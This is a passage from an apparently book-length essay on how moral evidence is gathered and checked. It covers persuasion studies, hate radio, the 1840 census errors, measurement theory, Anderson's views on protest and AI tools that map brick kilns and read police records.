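| | Health drama | *New Dawn* |
|---|---|---|
| Violence comes about suddenly (1–4) | 2.81 | 2.78 |
| Marriage between groups brings peace (1–4) | 3.65 | 3.59 |
| People can recover from trauma (1–4) | 3.49 | 3.29 |
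| It is naive to trust (1–4) | 2.01 | 1.81 |
| Empathy with other Rwandans (1–4) | 3.41 | 3.52 |
| Dissenting opinions about the stereo, all six groups | 1 | 7 |
| Remarks about the group's ability to cooperate, all six groups | 1 | 7 |

The writers wanted to teach listeners that violence builds up gradually and that people can recover from trauma, but *New Dawn* listeners were no more likely to believe the first and less likely to believe the second. Many had lived through the genocide and trusted their own memories. One said that the violence "fell upon us like a sudden rain".

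Paluck found that the drama had instead changed what listeners thought was normal or proper. They were more likely to say that people should speak up when they disagree. If someone had a 50 percent chance of telling their children to marry within their own group, a year of *New Dawn* would have lowered it to about 40 percent. When the health groups received the stereo, somebody usually proposed giving it to the local official and the others agreed, but in the *New Dawn* groups somebody usually objected.

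The line between norms and beliefs is less clear than Paluck's summary suggests. She counts "It is naive to trust" as a norm, but it could equally be a belief. Answers to it also shifted no more than answers about recovery from trauma, which moved in the wrong direction. The study covered only 12 communities, and its conclusion about behaviour rests on a handful of remarks. The stereo is still its best evidence, because people thought the research was over and had something valuable to lose.

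A larger trial in Uganda supports the general pattern. In 2020 Donald Green, Anna Wilke and Jasper Cooper reported on short video dramas about violence against women, which more than 10,000 people in 112 villages had watched. Several months later, viewers were no less likely to condone such violence. But women in villages where the dramas were shown were more willing to report it to the authorities, and fewer of them had suffered it.

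Encouraging listeners to discuss a broadcast doesn't always make them more tolerant. In eastern Congo, Paluck compared a radio drama on its own with the same drama followed by a talk show that encouraged discussion. The talk show's listeners talked more, but they became less tolerant and less willing to help people they disliked.

### Conversations on the doorstep

Unlike a radio character, a canvasser can listen to voters talk about their own lives. In December 2014 *Science* published a study by Michael LaCour and Donald Green, which reported that a short conversation with a canvasser could change people's minds about same-sex marriage for months. Two graduate students, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, tried to repeat the study and noticed that the data looked wrong. According to Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016), LaCour admitted to falsifying some of the details,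 and the journal retracted the study in May 2015. By then, many campaigners had taken the study as a model.

Broockman and Kalla (2016) then ran a real trial in Miami, where the county had just banned discrimination against transgender people. Canvassers showed voters a video with arguments on both sides, asked about a time when others had judged them for being different, and invited them to compare that experience with a transgender person's. The conversation took about ten minutes. A second group of voters talked about recycling instead. Both groups were made up of people who had opened the door, since they may differ from people who stay inside.

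The researchers measured opinions through online surveys that seemed unrelated to the canvassing. The conversation made voters about 10 points warmer towards transgender people on a 0-to-100 scale. By comparison, Americans' average warmth towards gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The effect lasted at least three months and was similar whether or not the canvasser was transgender. The researchers found no effect on support for the law until they added a definition of "transgender" to the question, after which the canvassed group was 0.36 points more favourable on a seven-point scale. An advertisement attacking such laws lowered support in both groups, but the gap remained.

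Only 501 of the more than 68,000 people the researchers invited to a survey took part in the conversations, so they were not typical voters. Later trials found much smaller effects. In 2020 Kalla and Broockman published three experiments in which 230 canvassers spoke to 6,869 voters about unauthorised immigrants or transgender people. Conversations that used only arguments had no effect. When canvassers also exchanged personal stories with voters and did not judge them, attitudes improved by 0.04 to 0.08 standard deviations, and in the first experiment the change lasted at least four months. This is a small gain for a lot of work, though an AI system could hold such conversations at far lower cost.

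Broockman and Kalla could not say in 2016 which part of the conversation had worked. Their later experiments suggest that hearing about an outsider's experience matters most, and that asking voters to recall their own adds little. This supports using stories as a moral instrument, because a story can tell listeners about a life they know nothing about. It also makes it important that the story is true.

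### Hate radio

Ten years before *New Dawn*, Rwandans listened to Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a lively station run by Hutu extremists. Its presenters called Tutsis cockroaches, urged listeners to kill them in "self-defence", and sometimes said where to find particular people.

In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott tried to measure how many people joined in the Rwandan genocide because of radio broadcasts. He used the terrain and the position of the transmitters to calculate each village's reception, then compared it with the number of people prosecuted there for violence during the genocide. A ridge can block the signal to one village but not its neighbour, regardless of how the villagers feel about Tutsis. Comparing listeners with non-listeners would not have worked, because people who already hated Tutsis may have been keener to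 tune in.

Villages with one standard deviation more coverage had 12 to 13 percent more participants. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that the station was responsible for about 51,000 of the 509,000 people prosecuted, or 10 percent. Reception of another station, which did not call for genocide, had no such effect. Most of the increase in organised militia violence came from villages whose neighbours had good reception. He estimates that about 16,000 people joined militias because of broadcasts received in neighbouring villages, and 6,000 because they heard the station in their own. A few listeners probably recruited others nearby.

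Gordon Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objected that Yanagizawa-Drott had data on radio reception but no survey of who was listening. In half of the localities, no more than about a tenth of the area had reception. Researchers who used similar methods elsewhere, for example on Serbian radio in Croatia, had checked that better reception meant more listening. Danning also found that adding reception to the statistical model did not help it predict violence in places left out when the model was fitted. He worked for an American free-speech organisation, which had an interest in the answer, but his objection about listening is sound. The prediction test is less damaging, because a real effect of 10 percent could easily be hidden by the many other causes of differences in violence between villages.

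The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed perpetrators for *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007). He rejected the common view that RTLM was a primary cause of the genocide and found that its effects depended on the situation. This conflicts less with Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate than it seems to, because that estimate implies that 90 percent of the participants would have taken part without the station.

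Much of RTLM's influence may have come from changing what listeners thought others would accept, rather than what they felt. Its broadcasts told them that the government would not punish them for killing Tutsis or taking their property. Many killers were not especially prejudiced, according to studies that Paluck cites, but the authorities, their neighbours and the media made killing seem normal and necessary. *New Dawn* also appears to have influenced listeners' sense of what other people accept, but in the opposite direction.

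### *The Birth of a Nation*

D. W. Griffith's film *The Birth of a Nation* (1915) made a more conventional appeal to sympathy. It follows two white families through the American Civil War and its aftermath. In one scene a freed slave, played by a white actor in black make-up, pursues a young white woman until she jumps off a cliff. The film presents the Ku Klux Klan, which had terrorised black Southerners after the war, as heroes who ride to the rescue. Audiences cheered as loudly in the North as in the South.

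*Reconciliation Narratives* (Esposito, Rotesi and colleagues, 2021) traced the language of *The Birth of a Nation* through newspapers and found that it spread into public talk about patriotism and the reunion of North and South. The film increased white Northerners' sympathy for their former enemies by portraying black Americans as a threat to both.

Desmond Ang's paper *The Birth of a Nation* (2023) estimates the effect of the film of that name on lynchings and race riots. Distributors took the film from town to town for almost five years, with an orchestra, so it reached 621 counties at different times. Ang compared each county before and after the film arrived, and found that a lynching was about four times as likely as usual in the following month. When he assigned the counties random arrival dates 500 times, the increase was as large only twice. However, the result depends on a few events,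 because only 15 of the counties had a lynching or race riot in the year after the film came. By the ordinary statistical test, the increase in lynchings just missed significance (p = 0.06), and the increase in riots was far from significant.

Ang's second question was whether the film helped to revive the Klan, which had died out in the 1870s. By 1930, 56 percent of the counties that had shown it had a Klan chapter at some point, compared with 25 percent of the others. But the film went mainly to larger, richer towns, which might have differed anyway. Ang therefore used an instrumental variable, something that changes who saw the film but should not affect the Klan in any other way. He chose whether a county already had a theatre in 1914:

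effect of film = difference in Klan chapters / difference in screenings

Both differences are between counties with and without a theatre. For example, if theatres raised the chance of a screening by 20 percentage points and the chance of a Klan chapter by 13, the film's effect would be 13/20, or 65 percentage points. Ang's actual estimate, after adjusting for population and other differences, was 66 points.

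The method fails if theatres and Klan chapters appeared in the same places for some other reason, such as a lively town centre where recruiters could hold meetings. Ang offers two checks. Theatres that opened after the film's tour did not predict Klan chapters, and neither did theatres in Kansas, where the governor had banned the film. Kansas has only 105 counties, so the second check is weak. Ang also reports that the Klan had 50 to 100 percent more members relative to population in Kansas than in neighbouring Nebraska and Missouri, so evidently people could join in large numbers without seeing the film.

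Robert Kaestner, in *A Critique of “The Birth of a Nation: Media and Racial Hate”* (2023), called Ang's analysis "ill-conceived and poorly executed" and argued that historians had already explained the Klan's rise. They usually stress the salesmen the Klan hired from 1920, who kept part of each new member's joining fee. An effect of 66 points, twice the raw difference, does look too large. The film's influence on William Simmons, the Klan's founder, is much better documented. He placed recruiting notices beside the film's showtimes in Atlanta. His Klan also took two practices from Griffith's fiction that the original Klan had not followed, wearing white robes as a uniform and burning crosses.

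Griffith insisted that his film was accurate and reportedly offered $10,000 to anyone who could find an error. Woodrow Wilson watched it at the White House and is said to have called it "all so terribly true".

### Bloom's case against empathy

The psychologist Paul Bloom thinks such cases show what is wrong with empathy, by which he means feeling what another person seems to feel. In *Against Empathy* (2016), he compares it to a spotlight that lights up one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. People tend to point it at those who are attractive or similar to themselves. Empathy is also insensitive to numbers. It is easy to feel for a parent whose child suffers a bad reaction to a vaccine, but nobody can feel for the unknown children who would have died without the vaccine. Bloom adds that empathy with victims often drives cruelty, as when stories about assaulted white women incited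 lynch mobs. He would rather people relied on compassion, meaning concern for others without sharing their pain, and on reasoning about what helps.

One of Bloom's main pieces of evidence is an experiment that Batson and colleagues published in 1995. Students heard an interview with Sheri, a seriously ill ten-year-old, and could move her up a waiting list for treatment, ahead of children who needed it more or had waited longer. A third of those who had tried to stay objective moved her up, compared with nearly three quarters of those who had imagined how she felt. Each group had only about thirty students. Bloom also relied on the identifiable victim effect, which has since failed to replicate, so the claim that empathy is insensitive to the number of people affected is now less secure than the claim that it favors some people over others.

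Defenders reply that empathy does not have to make the decision. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued in *Poetic Justice* (1995) that reading novels should supplement, never replace, rules, evidence and economic analysis. Imagining a prisoner's life may help a judge notice which facts matter, but the judge still has to establish them. Thomas Clarkson, for example, became so distressed while writing a prize essay on slavery in 1785 that he could hardly sleep. He later recalled getting off his horse on the road to London and thinking that if what he had written was true, somebody should put an end to it. His distress made him act, and the need to find out whether the essay was true led him to the muster rolls.

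This reply rebuts the view that people would judge better without empathy, since facts that nobody cares about seldom start an inquiry. But it doesn't answer Bloom's point about the spotlight, because an inquiry that begins with sympathy begins where someone had a camera or a good story. That is why readers knew about the birds killed by the *Exxon Valdez* but not about those in the oil ponds.

Strong feeling is also not evidence that a story is true. Viewers wept over Nsala's daughter, who was real, and over Griffith's heroine, who was invented to justify the Klan. In October 1990 a fifteen-year-old Kuwaiti girl named Nayirah told members of the US Congress, in tears, that she had seen Iraqi soldiers take babies out of incubators and leave them to die on a hospital floor. Television stations across the country showed her, and several senators repeated the story before the Senate voted 52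 to 47 to authorise war. Few people knew that she was the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador in Washington, or that a public relations firm working for Kuwait's cause had helped prepare her testimony. In April 1991, after the war had ended, Amnesty International withdrew its claim that more than 300 babies had died this way. Its investigators had by then visited the hospitals and talked to the staff.

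## What separated reliable instruments from misleading ones

Nayirah's false story persuaded people partly because she told it in tears, but a false statistic misled Americans in the 1840s without any emotional appeal. The 1840 census was the first in which the US government tried to count the "insane" and "idiots", the words then used for people with mental illnesses or intellectual disabilities. Assistants to the federal marshals went from house to house and recorded black and white people with these conditions in separate columns.

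| | Free states | Slave states |
|---|---|---|
| White population | 9,557,065 | 4,632,153 |
| White "insane or idiot" | 1 in 995 | 1 in 945 |
| Black population | 171,894 | 2,701,491 |
| Black "insane or idiot" | 1 in 144.5 | 1 in 1,558 |

The rate was about the same in both regions for white people, but for black people it was about eleven times as high in the free states. In Maine, it was one in 14 black residents.

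Defenders of slavery thought they finally had proof that freedom harmed black people. Library of Virginia (2020) quotes an 1843 article in the *Southern Literary Messenger*, a Richmond magazine, which called slaves "the happiest class on this continent". Britain wanted Texas, then an independent republic, to end slavery. Secretary of State John C. Calhoun replied in an April 1844 letter to the British minister in Washington. Citing the census, he wrote that in the states that had freed their slaves, one black person in six was deaf, blind, insane, an "idiot", a pauper or in prison.

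### Jarvis compares two columns

Edward Jarvis, a Massachusetts physician, believed the figures at first, and in September 1842 he published the explanation that slavery spared people the strain of running their own lives. He then compared, town by town, the number of black residents with the number of black "insane and idiots," which the government had printed in separate sets of columns. He published the full results in January 1844.

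| Town | Black residents | Black "insane or idiot" |
|---|---|---|
| Scarborough, Maine | 0 | 6 |
| Freetown, Massachusetts | 0 | 2 |
| Plympton, Massachusetts | 2 | 4 |
| Shelby, New York | 1 | 7 |
| Worcester, Massachusetts | 151 | 133 |

The largest error was at Worcester, where 133 of the 151 black residents were listed as insane, even though 36 of the 151 were under ten years old. Jarvis explained in *Insanity Among the Coloured Population of the Free States* that the 133 were white patients in the state mental hospital. Removing only these patients changed the insanity rate for black people in Massachusetts from one in 43 to one in 129. According to *Jarvis on Insanity*, an article in a Louisville medical journal that February, Jarvis wanted Congress to have the original papers checked.

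The American Statistical Association appointed Jarvis and two other members to investigate further, and they read the handwritten returns for Massachusetts. The official who counted Worcester had listed 133 black patients in the household of the hospital's superintendent, but had written on another page that no black people lived there. In the town of Pepperell, an assistant recorded fifteen white patients, a clerk who summarised the returns listed them as black, and the printed edition listed them as white. The state's medical society asked nearly every household recorded as having a black patient. Most had no black patient, though many had a white patient whom the marshals had missed.

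Harriet Beecher Stowe, the author of *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, later accused officials of falsifying the census. Carelessness is a more likely cause of the original errors, because columns that had nothing to do with slavery were just as bad. The number of miners in the country was 15,210 in one volume and 47,558 in another. The U.S. Census Bureau's *William Augustus Weaver* attributes the errors to a badly designed form with 80 columns.

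### The record stays wrong

Free black New Yorkers answered Calhoun within three weeks by holding a mass meeting and sending the Senate a memorial by James McCune Smith, a black physician, now reprinted as Smith's *Protest Against Racism*. The memorial listed 186 black "insane" people in 115 towns where the same census found no black residents. Excluding these impossible cases and the Worcester patients lowered the rate in the free states to about one in 200.

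The New Yorkers thought this was still far too high and gave other evidence. The asylum on Blackwell's Island, which served New York City, had 17 black patients, about one for every thousand black residents. The physician at Maine's asylum said there were fewer than five black lunatics in his state, where the census counted 94. An asylum's count leaves out patients who live at home, so the New York figure is probably too low, but it did not depend on the marshals. Smith's comparison of the columns was less independent because, as *Foreshadowing Du Bois* (Harris 2024) points out, he had learned of the error from Jarvis.

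John Quincy Adams, the former president and then a congressman, presented petitions for a correction, and in December 1844 he became chairman of a House committee on the errors. Calhoun first replied that there were no serious ones. When Congress insisted, he gave the review to William Weaver, who had run the census and had eight slaves in his household. Weaver admitted the mistake at Worcester. There were 79 other places with more black patients than black residents, and he said that Jarvis had misread eleven of them and that vagrants explained most of the rest. He argued that any remaining errors were as likely to be on one side as on the other and would roughly cancel out.

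Weaver's last argument is wrong, for a reason Margo Anderson (2016) gives in *ASA and Census … A Long and Productive Relationship*. The black population of the North was so small that a few white patients recorded as black could greatly raise its rate. Suppose the true rate was 1 in 1,000 for everybody, and officials put one in ten patients of each race in the wrong column. In the free states, 956 white patients would enter the black column and only 17 black patients would leave it. The black rate would appear to be 1 in 155, close to the published figure. In the slave states, the same error rate would give 1 in 933.

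Congress never corrected the returns, and doctors went on using them. In *Observations on Insanity, and Its Treatment in Private Practice* (1846), John Evans fixed the Worcester error but still compared insanity rates of one in 163 among free black people and one in 1,557 among slaves. Congress did reform the 1850 census, with advice from Jarvis and other statisticians. Officials listed each free person by name, and a central office in Washington totalled the results.

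The new figures contradicted Calhoun. *Ratio of Deaths, Insanity, Blindness, Etc*, published in a medical journal in 1853, gives one insane person for every 1,338 free black people, one for every 1,280 white people and one for every 11,010 slaves. The last figure is too low to believe and probably reflects what owners noticed or chose to report. Jarvis could expose patients who did not exist by comparing columns, but he could not find patients whom the marshals had left out that way.

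### What the critics needed

Jarvis could make his check because the government had printed figures for every town. State totals alone would have contained the same errors, but he could not have detected them. The Bryce committee, by contrast, withheld its witnesses' names, so nobody outside the committee could test their stories.

Critics also need access to the sources behind the published figures. The marshals' papers for Massachusetts were open to the public in a Boston office, and Theodore Weld had likewise invited doubters to come and read the slaveholders' advertisements. The people with the strongest motive to look were those who were insulted by the figures and those who opposed slavery. Letting only supporters examine an instrument therefore excludes its most careful readers.

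Jarvis could find errors in the 1840 census without knowing the true rate of insanity among black Americans, because he knew that a town with no black residents has no black patients and that the patients at Worcester were white. Checks against known answers are often possible even when the quantity people care about is unknown.

The process for correcting the census failed. Calhoun had the power to correct the mistake, but he was using it to his advantage, and he picked a reviewer who had worked on the census himself. Emily Oster handled her error better by retracting her hepatitis explanation, but that depended on her honesty. It is safer to have someone who neither produced the figure nor benefits from it decide whether to correct it, and to attach the correction to the original so that later readers see both.

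The New Yorkers disputed Calhoun's figures because they were false and doing damage. But even a perfectly accurate census would not have been a good guide to whether slavery was right, since it would have measured only one part of what slavery did to people. If freedom really had brought more mental illness, that would have been a reason to find out why and to treat the patients, not to own them.

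These features also come from cases whose outcomes are already known, which makes it easy to pick features that fit. The census had detailed figures, open papers and a simple check against known answers, and it still misled people for years. The features make errors easier to find, but they don't force people to give up an error they find useful.

### How a hundred witnesses can count as nine

In all fifteen free states and territories, the recorded rate of insanity was higher among black residents than among white ones. The same mistake had the same effect in each place, because every official had used the same confusing form and white people greatly outnumbered black people in all of them. A reader could easily have taken the fifteen results for separate confirmations.

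Statisticians can work out how much evidence is left when sources share mistakes. Suppose that n witnesses each estimate the number of people killed in a raid, that their errors are equally large on average, and that any two witnesses' errors have a correlation of ρ (rho). If ρ is 0, one witness's error says nothing about another's. If ρ is 1, they all make the same error. Let σ² be the variance of one witness's error, which is the average of its square. The variance of the error in the witnesses' average is then:

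σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

With independent witnesses it would be σ² / n. The effective sample size is the number of independent witnesses whose average would be equally accurate:

effective n = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 100 witnesses and a ρ of 0.1, this is 100 / 10.9, or about nine.

| Witnesses | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 50.3 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
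| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91.0 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

Adding more witnesses never raises the effective number above 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.1, going from 100 witnesses to 1,000 raises it by less than one. Adding a second group of 100 whose errors are unrelated to the first group's would double it from about 9 to 18. Investigators therefore usually do better to look for a different kind of source than for more of the same, as the New Yorkers did when they turned from the census to the asylums.

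Investigators rarely know ρ. If they have many cases with known answers, they can estimate it by checking whether the sources tend to be wrong together. Otherwise they have to ask how the sources might be connected. Refugees who shared a boat may have heard the same rumour. Organisations may learn of the same deaths because they work in the same towns, as the overlapping lists in Peru showed. The formula also treats all pairs of witnesses alike, but ten members of one family may share a mistake that the other ninety witnesses do not make. It is best used as a reminder that many witnesses may provide less evidence than their number suggests, not as a way to calculate exactly how much less.

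### Improving thermometers without a standard

A known-answer check can't be used on moral questions, because they have no agreed answers. The makers of the first thermometers had a similar problem, which the philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). To find out whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, experimenters have to compare its volume with its temperature, which requires a thermometer they already trust.

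People first judged temperature by touch. They then built thermoscopes, unnumbered tubes in which air or liquid expanded to show which of two things was warmer. People trusted thermoscopes because they agreed with touch in obvious cases, and later used them to correct touch. After someone has held one hand in hot water and the other in cold, the same lukewarm water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermoscope gives a single reading.

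To put numbers on a thermometer, experimenters needed fixed points, such as the temperature of boiling water. They then found that this temperature varied more than they had assumed, and that the temperature of the steam above the water, at a set pressure, varied less. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to compare types of thermometer without knowing the true temperature, by checking whether thermometers of the same type matched each other. At high temperatures, the readings of mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass differed by several degrees, while those of air thermometers filled to different densities were close. Regnault preferred air thermometers because two different readings of the same temperature can't both be right.

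In what Chang calls epistemic iteration, people start from a standard they know is imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. This is encouraging for moral instruments, because it shows that improvement need not begin with a perfect standard. Surveys of rape similarly started from an accepted legal definition and then corrected the common belief that rapists are usually strangers.

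Regnault's test also carries over, and the consistency checks on the bird survey applied it. But passing such a test means much less in morals than in physics. Heat acts on an air thermometer regardless of what the experimenter hopes to see, so close agreement between such thermometers is hard to get by accident. A group of slaveholders could make their moral judgments agree perfectly by leaving out everybody who objected. Physicists also gained a separate check when William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the theory of heat engines to define temperature without relying on any particular fluid. Moral philosophers have theories too, but no experiment has brought them to agree on one. Chang's account therefore justifies starting with imperfect judgments and discarding inconsistent instruments, but it does not guarantee that repeated correction leads towards the moral truth.

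### Why distrusted officials like rules

An instrument may also spread for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter calls quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". He argues that officials adopt strict numerical rules mainly when they face distrust from outsiders. Experts with secure authority prefer to use their judgment, while those who expect attack want a procedure they can point to as the source of a decision.

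His main American example is the Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences. A 1936 law allowed federal flood works only if the benefits exceeded the costs. Railways, power companies and rival agencies challenged the Corps's figures, and over the following decades the Corps and other agencies made their methods more uniform. French state engineers, who belonged to a respected elite, also calculated costs and benefits, but they faced less pressure to reduce their decisions to a fixed rule.

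If Porter is right, a rule's popularity is poor evidence that it is valid. Uniform rules help different clerks reach the same total and give opponents something definite to check. But a rule can leave out the same harm every time, and its impersonal look discourages people from asking who chose the categories. Calhoun benefited from that look when he presented a slaveholder's argument as a census finding.

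Distrust can also improve validity if opponents have the skill and access to find mistakes. The EPA's economists had good reason to test so many assumptions, because they had to defend the lead rule to refiners and to a government that disliked regulation. Porter's account fits agencies better than it fits individuals such as Charles Booth, who counted London's poor because he wanted to know how many there were.

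### Power and protest

Weaver read the same evidence as Jarvis but saw vagrants. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that we should expect such failures when the people judging a practice have power over those it harms. They confuse what they want with what is right, and they don't notice because nobody can hold them to account. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she gives the example of the French philosopher Condorcet, who opposed slavery. He considered both slavery and the denial of equal rights to women unjust. He wanted women to have equal rights at once, but his plan for ending slavery would have made most slaves wait decades for their freedom.

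Anderson concludes that evidence and argument are not enough without what she calls contention, in which the people affected make claims of their own and back them with strikes, boycotts, escapes or other action that the powerful can't ignore. Contention also supplies information about what people will not accept. Slaveholders claimed that their slaves were better off than free workers in the North. Anderson replies that slaves kept escaping northward, while no stream of free workers went south to be enslaved. That comparison tested what slaves themselves preferred, without relying on census data.

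In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), Anderson proposes judging a moral change by the process that produced it, so that nobody has to assume the right answer in advance. Medical researchers trust a trial more when neither doctors nor patients know who got the real drug, because this removes a known bias. She argues that people should likewise have more confidence in a moral conclusion that has survived challenges from those with less power, though she does not claim that such conclusions are certain to be true. Her second method is experiments in living, in which people try out new rules and see whether everyone affected can accept the results. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) describes the societies that followed slavery in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as such experiments. Many white observers thought that freed people who left the sugar fields to grow their own food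 were lazy, but the freed people thought freedom meant working for themselves.

In *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, Agnes Tam doubts that Anderson's best-known case fits. Tam points out that most campaigners against the British slave trade were white Britons, and that Black abolitionists such as Olaudah Equiano were a small minority. Tam also argues that the public already knew the trade was wrong and put up with it because everyone else did, until campaigners made it a matter of national honour. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown similarly describes the campaign as making visible what people knew but preferred not to think about. On this view, the main obstacle was a social norm, not biased reasoning. Tam's objection is strong for the British public but weaker for the Liverpool merchants, who denied plain facts when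 their income depended on it.

A broader objection is that Anderson generalises from few cases. Most of her detailed evidence comes from the abolition of slavery, and her second example is the American civil rights movement. Almost everyone now agrees on who was right in both, so it is easy to credit whatever methods the winners used. A fair test would also count protests that failed and mass movements for bad causes. The Ku Klux Klan of the 1920s had millions of members, many of whom believed they were defending a wronged people. Anderson can answer that the Klan attacked people with less power, but then we have to judge who is oppressed before we can apply her method.

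The 1840 census supports a more modest version of her claim. The people whom the figures described had reason to doubt them and local knowledge that officials in Washington lacked, so an inquiry that ignored these people was more likely to stay wrong. Their protest still did not get the returns corrected. Protest also can't be necessary for all moral progress, since many countries have passed laws to protect animals and small children, who did not campaign for them. In those cases other people have to notice the harm and make the claim, and the victims can't correct them if they misunderstand it.

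## AI systems that gather evidence of harm

AI systems can now search for harms whose victims cannot easily protest, such as families held in debt bondage at a remote brick kiln or mice in a laboratory. They scan satellite images, read police files, interview people and score animals' faces for signs of pain. People can check at least some of these findings against the facts, and the systems' detections are often accurate. More serious mistakes tend to occur when people use a detection to claim that someone in particular was harmed.

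### Brick kilns seen from space

Many brick workers in South Asia take an advance from a kiln owner or labour contractor and then cannot leave until they have repaid it. *Slavery from Space* (Boyd, Jackson and colleagues, 2018) gave the first rigorous estimate of the number of kilns there, without using AI. The researchers divided the "Brick Belt", which covers 1.55 million square kilometres of Pakistan, northern India, Nepal and Bangladesh, into squares of 100 square kilometres and picked 320 of them at random. An expert examined each of these squares on Google Earth and found 1,142 kilns. Scaling this count up to the whole region gave an estimate of 55,387 kilns, with a 95 percent interval of 44,542 to 66,270.

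In a test area in Rajasthan, the expert found 262 of the 263 kilns that Boyd identified. A group of about 120 online volunteers found all 263, but also marked 16 other things, including disused kilns and roundabouts.

The volunteers' markings then helped to train a neural network, a program that learns to recognise objects from examples. Boyd, Perrat and colleagues (2021), in *Informing action for United Nations SDG target 8.7 and interdependent SDGs*, used it to map 66,455 kilns. Its precision was 98 percent, meaning that 98 percent of the objects it marked really were kilns. Its recall was 87 percent, meaning that it found 87 percent of the real kilns. Together these figures give a rough estimate of the true number:

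detections × precision / recall = 66,455 × 0.98 / 0.87 ≈ 74,900

This is above the top of the 2018 interval, perhaps partly because the industry had grown since the earlier images.

The newest large map of kilns, Mondal, Parab and colleagues' *SentinelKilnDB* (2025), uses free images in which each pixel covers ten metres. A model identified possible kilns across 2.8 million square kilometres, and 62,671 remained after people spent 208 hours checking them. Sustainability Lab, the group behind the map, reports that its counts for the districts of Uttar Pradesh have a correlation of 0.94 with an official survey. This shows that the map puts kilns in the right districts. The group also takes it as proof that the map is complete, but a map that missed exactly half the kilns in every district would have a correlation of 1.

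Accuracy also drops in unfamiliar places. In Sustainability Lab's *Benchmark Results*, models lost 15 to 25 percent of their score when tested far from their training region. *Detecting Brick Kiln Infrastructure at Scale* (Nazir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods in five cities using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. A simple program that looks for reddish ground scored 0.65 in Gazipur, Bangladesh, but only 0.17 in Kathmandu, where kilns stand among other buildings.

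### Why a kiln is not a victim

Even a perfect map would show only where bricks are made. Boyd and her co-authors wrote in 2021 that "we do not measure slavery per se". To estimate the number of victims, researchers also need to know how many people work at each kiln and what share of them are in forced labour, and estimates of that share vary enormously.

| Source | Workers covered | Share in forced labour |
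|---|---|---|
| Regmi | Nepal | 0.26% |
| UNICEF | Nepal | 3.5% |
| Random sample of kilns | Sindh, Pakistan | 16.5% |
| Workers recruiting one another | Sindh, Pakistan | 33.6% |
| Earlier studies cited by Boyd and colleagues | Brick Belt | 40–70% (debt bondage) |

Some of this variation is probably real, but definitions and methods also affect the figures. The two figures for Nepal appear to come from the same survey. Regmi (2020), in *Employment Relationship in the Brick Industry of Nepal*, counted only people who worked both involuntarily and under threat of a penalty, and found 453. Seven months later, UNICEF's *Ending forced and child labour in Nepal’s brick industry* (2021) put the number at 6,229 without explaining the increase.

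The two figures for Sindh come from parallel surveys of 800 workers each, conducted for *Estimating Prevalence of Forced Labor in the Brick Kiln Industry in Pakistan* (2025). For one, researchers interviewed ten households at each of 80 randomly chosen kilns. For the other, workers gave coupons to people they knew, who then recruited others. The second method produced twice the rate, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. *Results from the Field* (Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health, 2024) suggests that the place of the interview may affect what workers are willing to report, and satellite images can't correct for that.

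A precise map can also make a wrong number look more credible. Nazir and colleagues open their paper by saying that nearly 29.3 million people are in forced labour in the Brick Belt, citing the Global Slavery Index. But Walk Free's *Global Slavery Index 2023* (2023) gives 29.3 million as the number of people in all forms of modern slavery, including forced marriage, across Asia and the Pacific. The error greatly inflates the harm that readers will attribute to each kiln, though it doesn't affect how well the models find kilns.

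The maps are more useful for deciding where to look. Inspectors can use them to find unregistered kilns, and researchers can use them to draw a random sample of kilns before interviewing workers.

### Reading police files

In 2019 a new law opened many California police records to the public after decades of secrecy. Nearly 700 agencies sent journalists a disorganized mix of reports, autopsies, transcripts and videos. A coalition of newsrooms, universities and civil rights groups turned these into a public database, which opened in August 2025 with about 1.5 million pages. It covers shootings, other serious uses of force, and misconduct.

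The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), which Patrick Ball co-founded, helped build a database of California police misconduct records using large language models (LLMs). These are AI systems trained on text that answer questions and write in ordinary language. An LLM reads each file and extracts facts such as the date and type of incident. Staff use these facts to group the files into cases, and the LLM then reads each case again. South Africa's truth commission gave its data processors much the same work. According to Current's *California news coalition launches database of police misconduct records*, the project was using two inexpensive OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini.

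Staff checked the models by reading a sample of cases from every year and every type of agency and comparing their own answers with the output. HRDAG's *Millions of Pages of Police Use-of-Force Files Available through New Searchable Database* explains that the group demanded high precision because publishing a false fact about someone would do great damage. But it does not give the error rates, so outsiders can't tell how high the precision is or how many facts the models missed.

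People also review every case that a model classifies as misconduct, according to the Police Records Access Project database. This protects officers from false accusations, but it misses misconduct cases that the model put in another category. Only the sample checks can catch those, and a sample will contain few examples of a rare mistake.

The project also checks for entire cases that are missing by comparing its database with the deaths, uses of force and complaints that agencies report to the state's Department of Justice. When an incident appears in the state's data but not in the database, staff ask the agency for the file. Current's *How AI-assisted workflows are unlocking California police records* reports that this has turned up thousands of additional cases. The check works only for incidents that the agency reported to the state.

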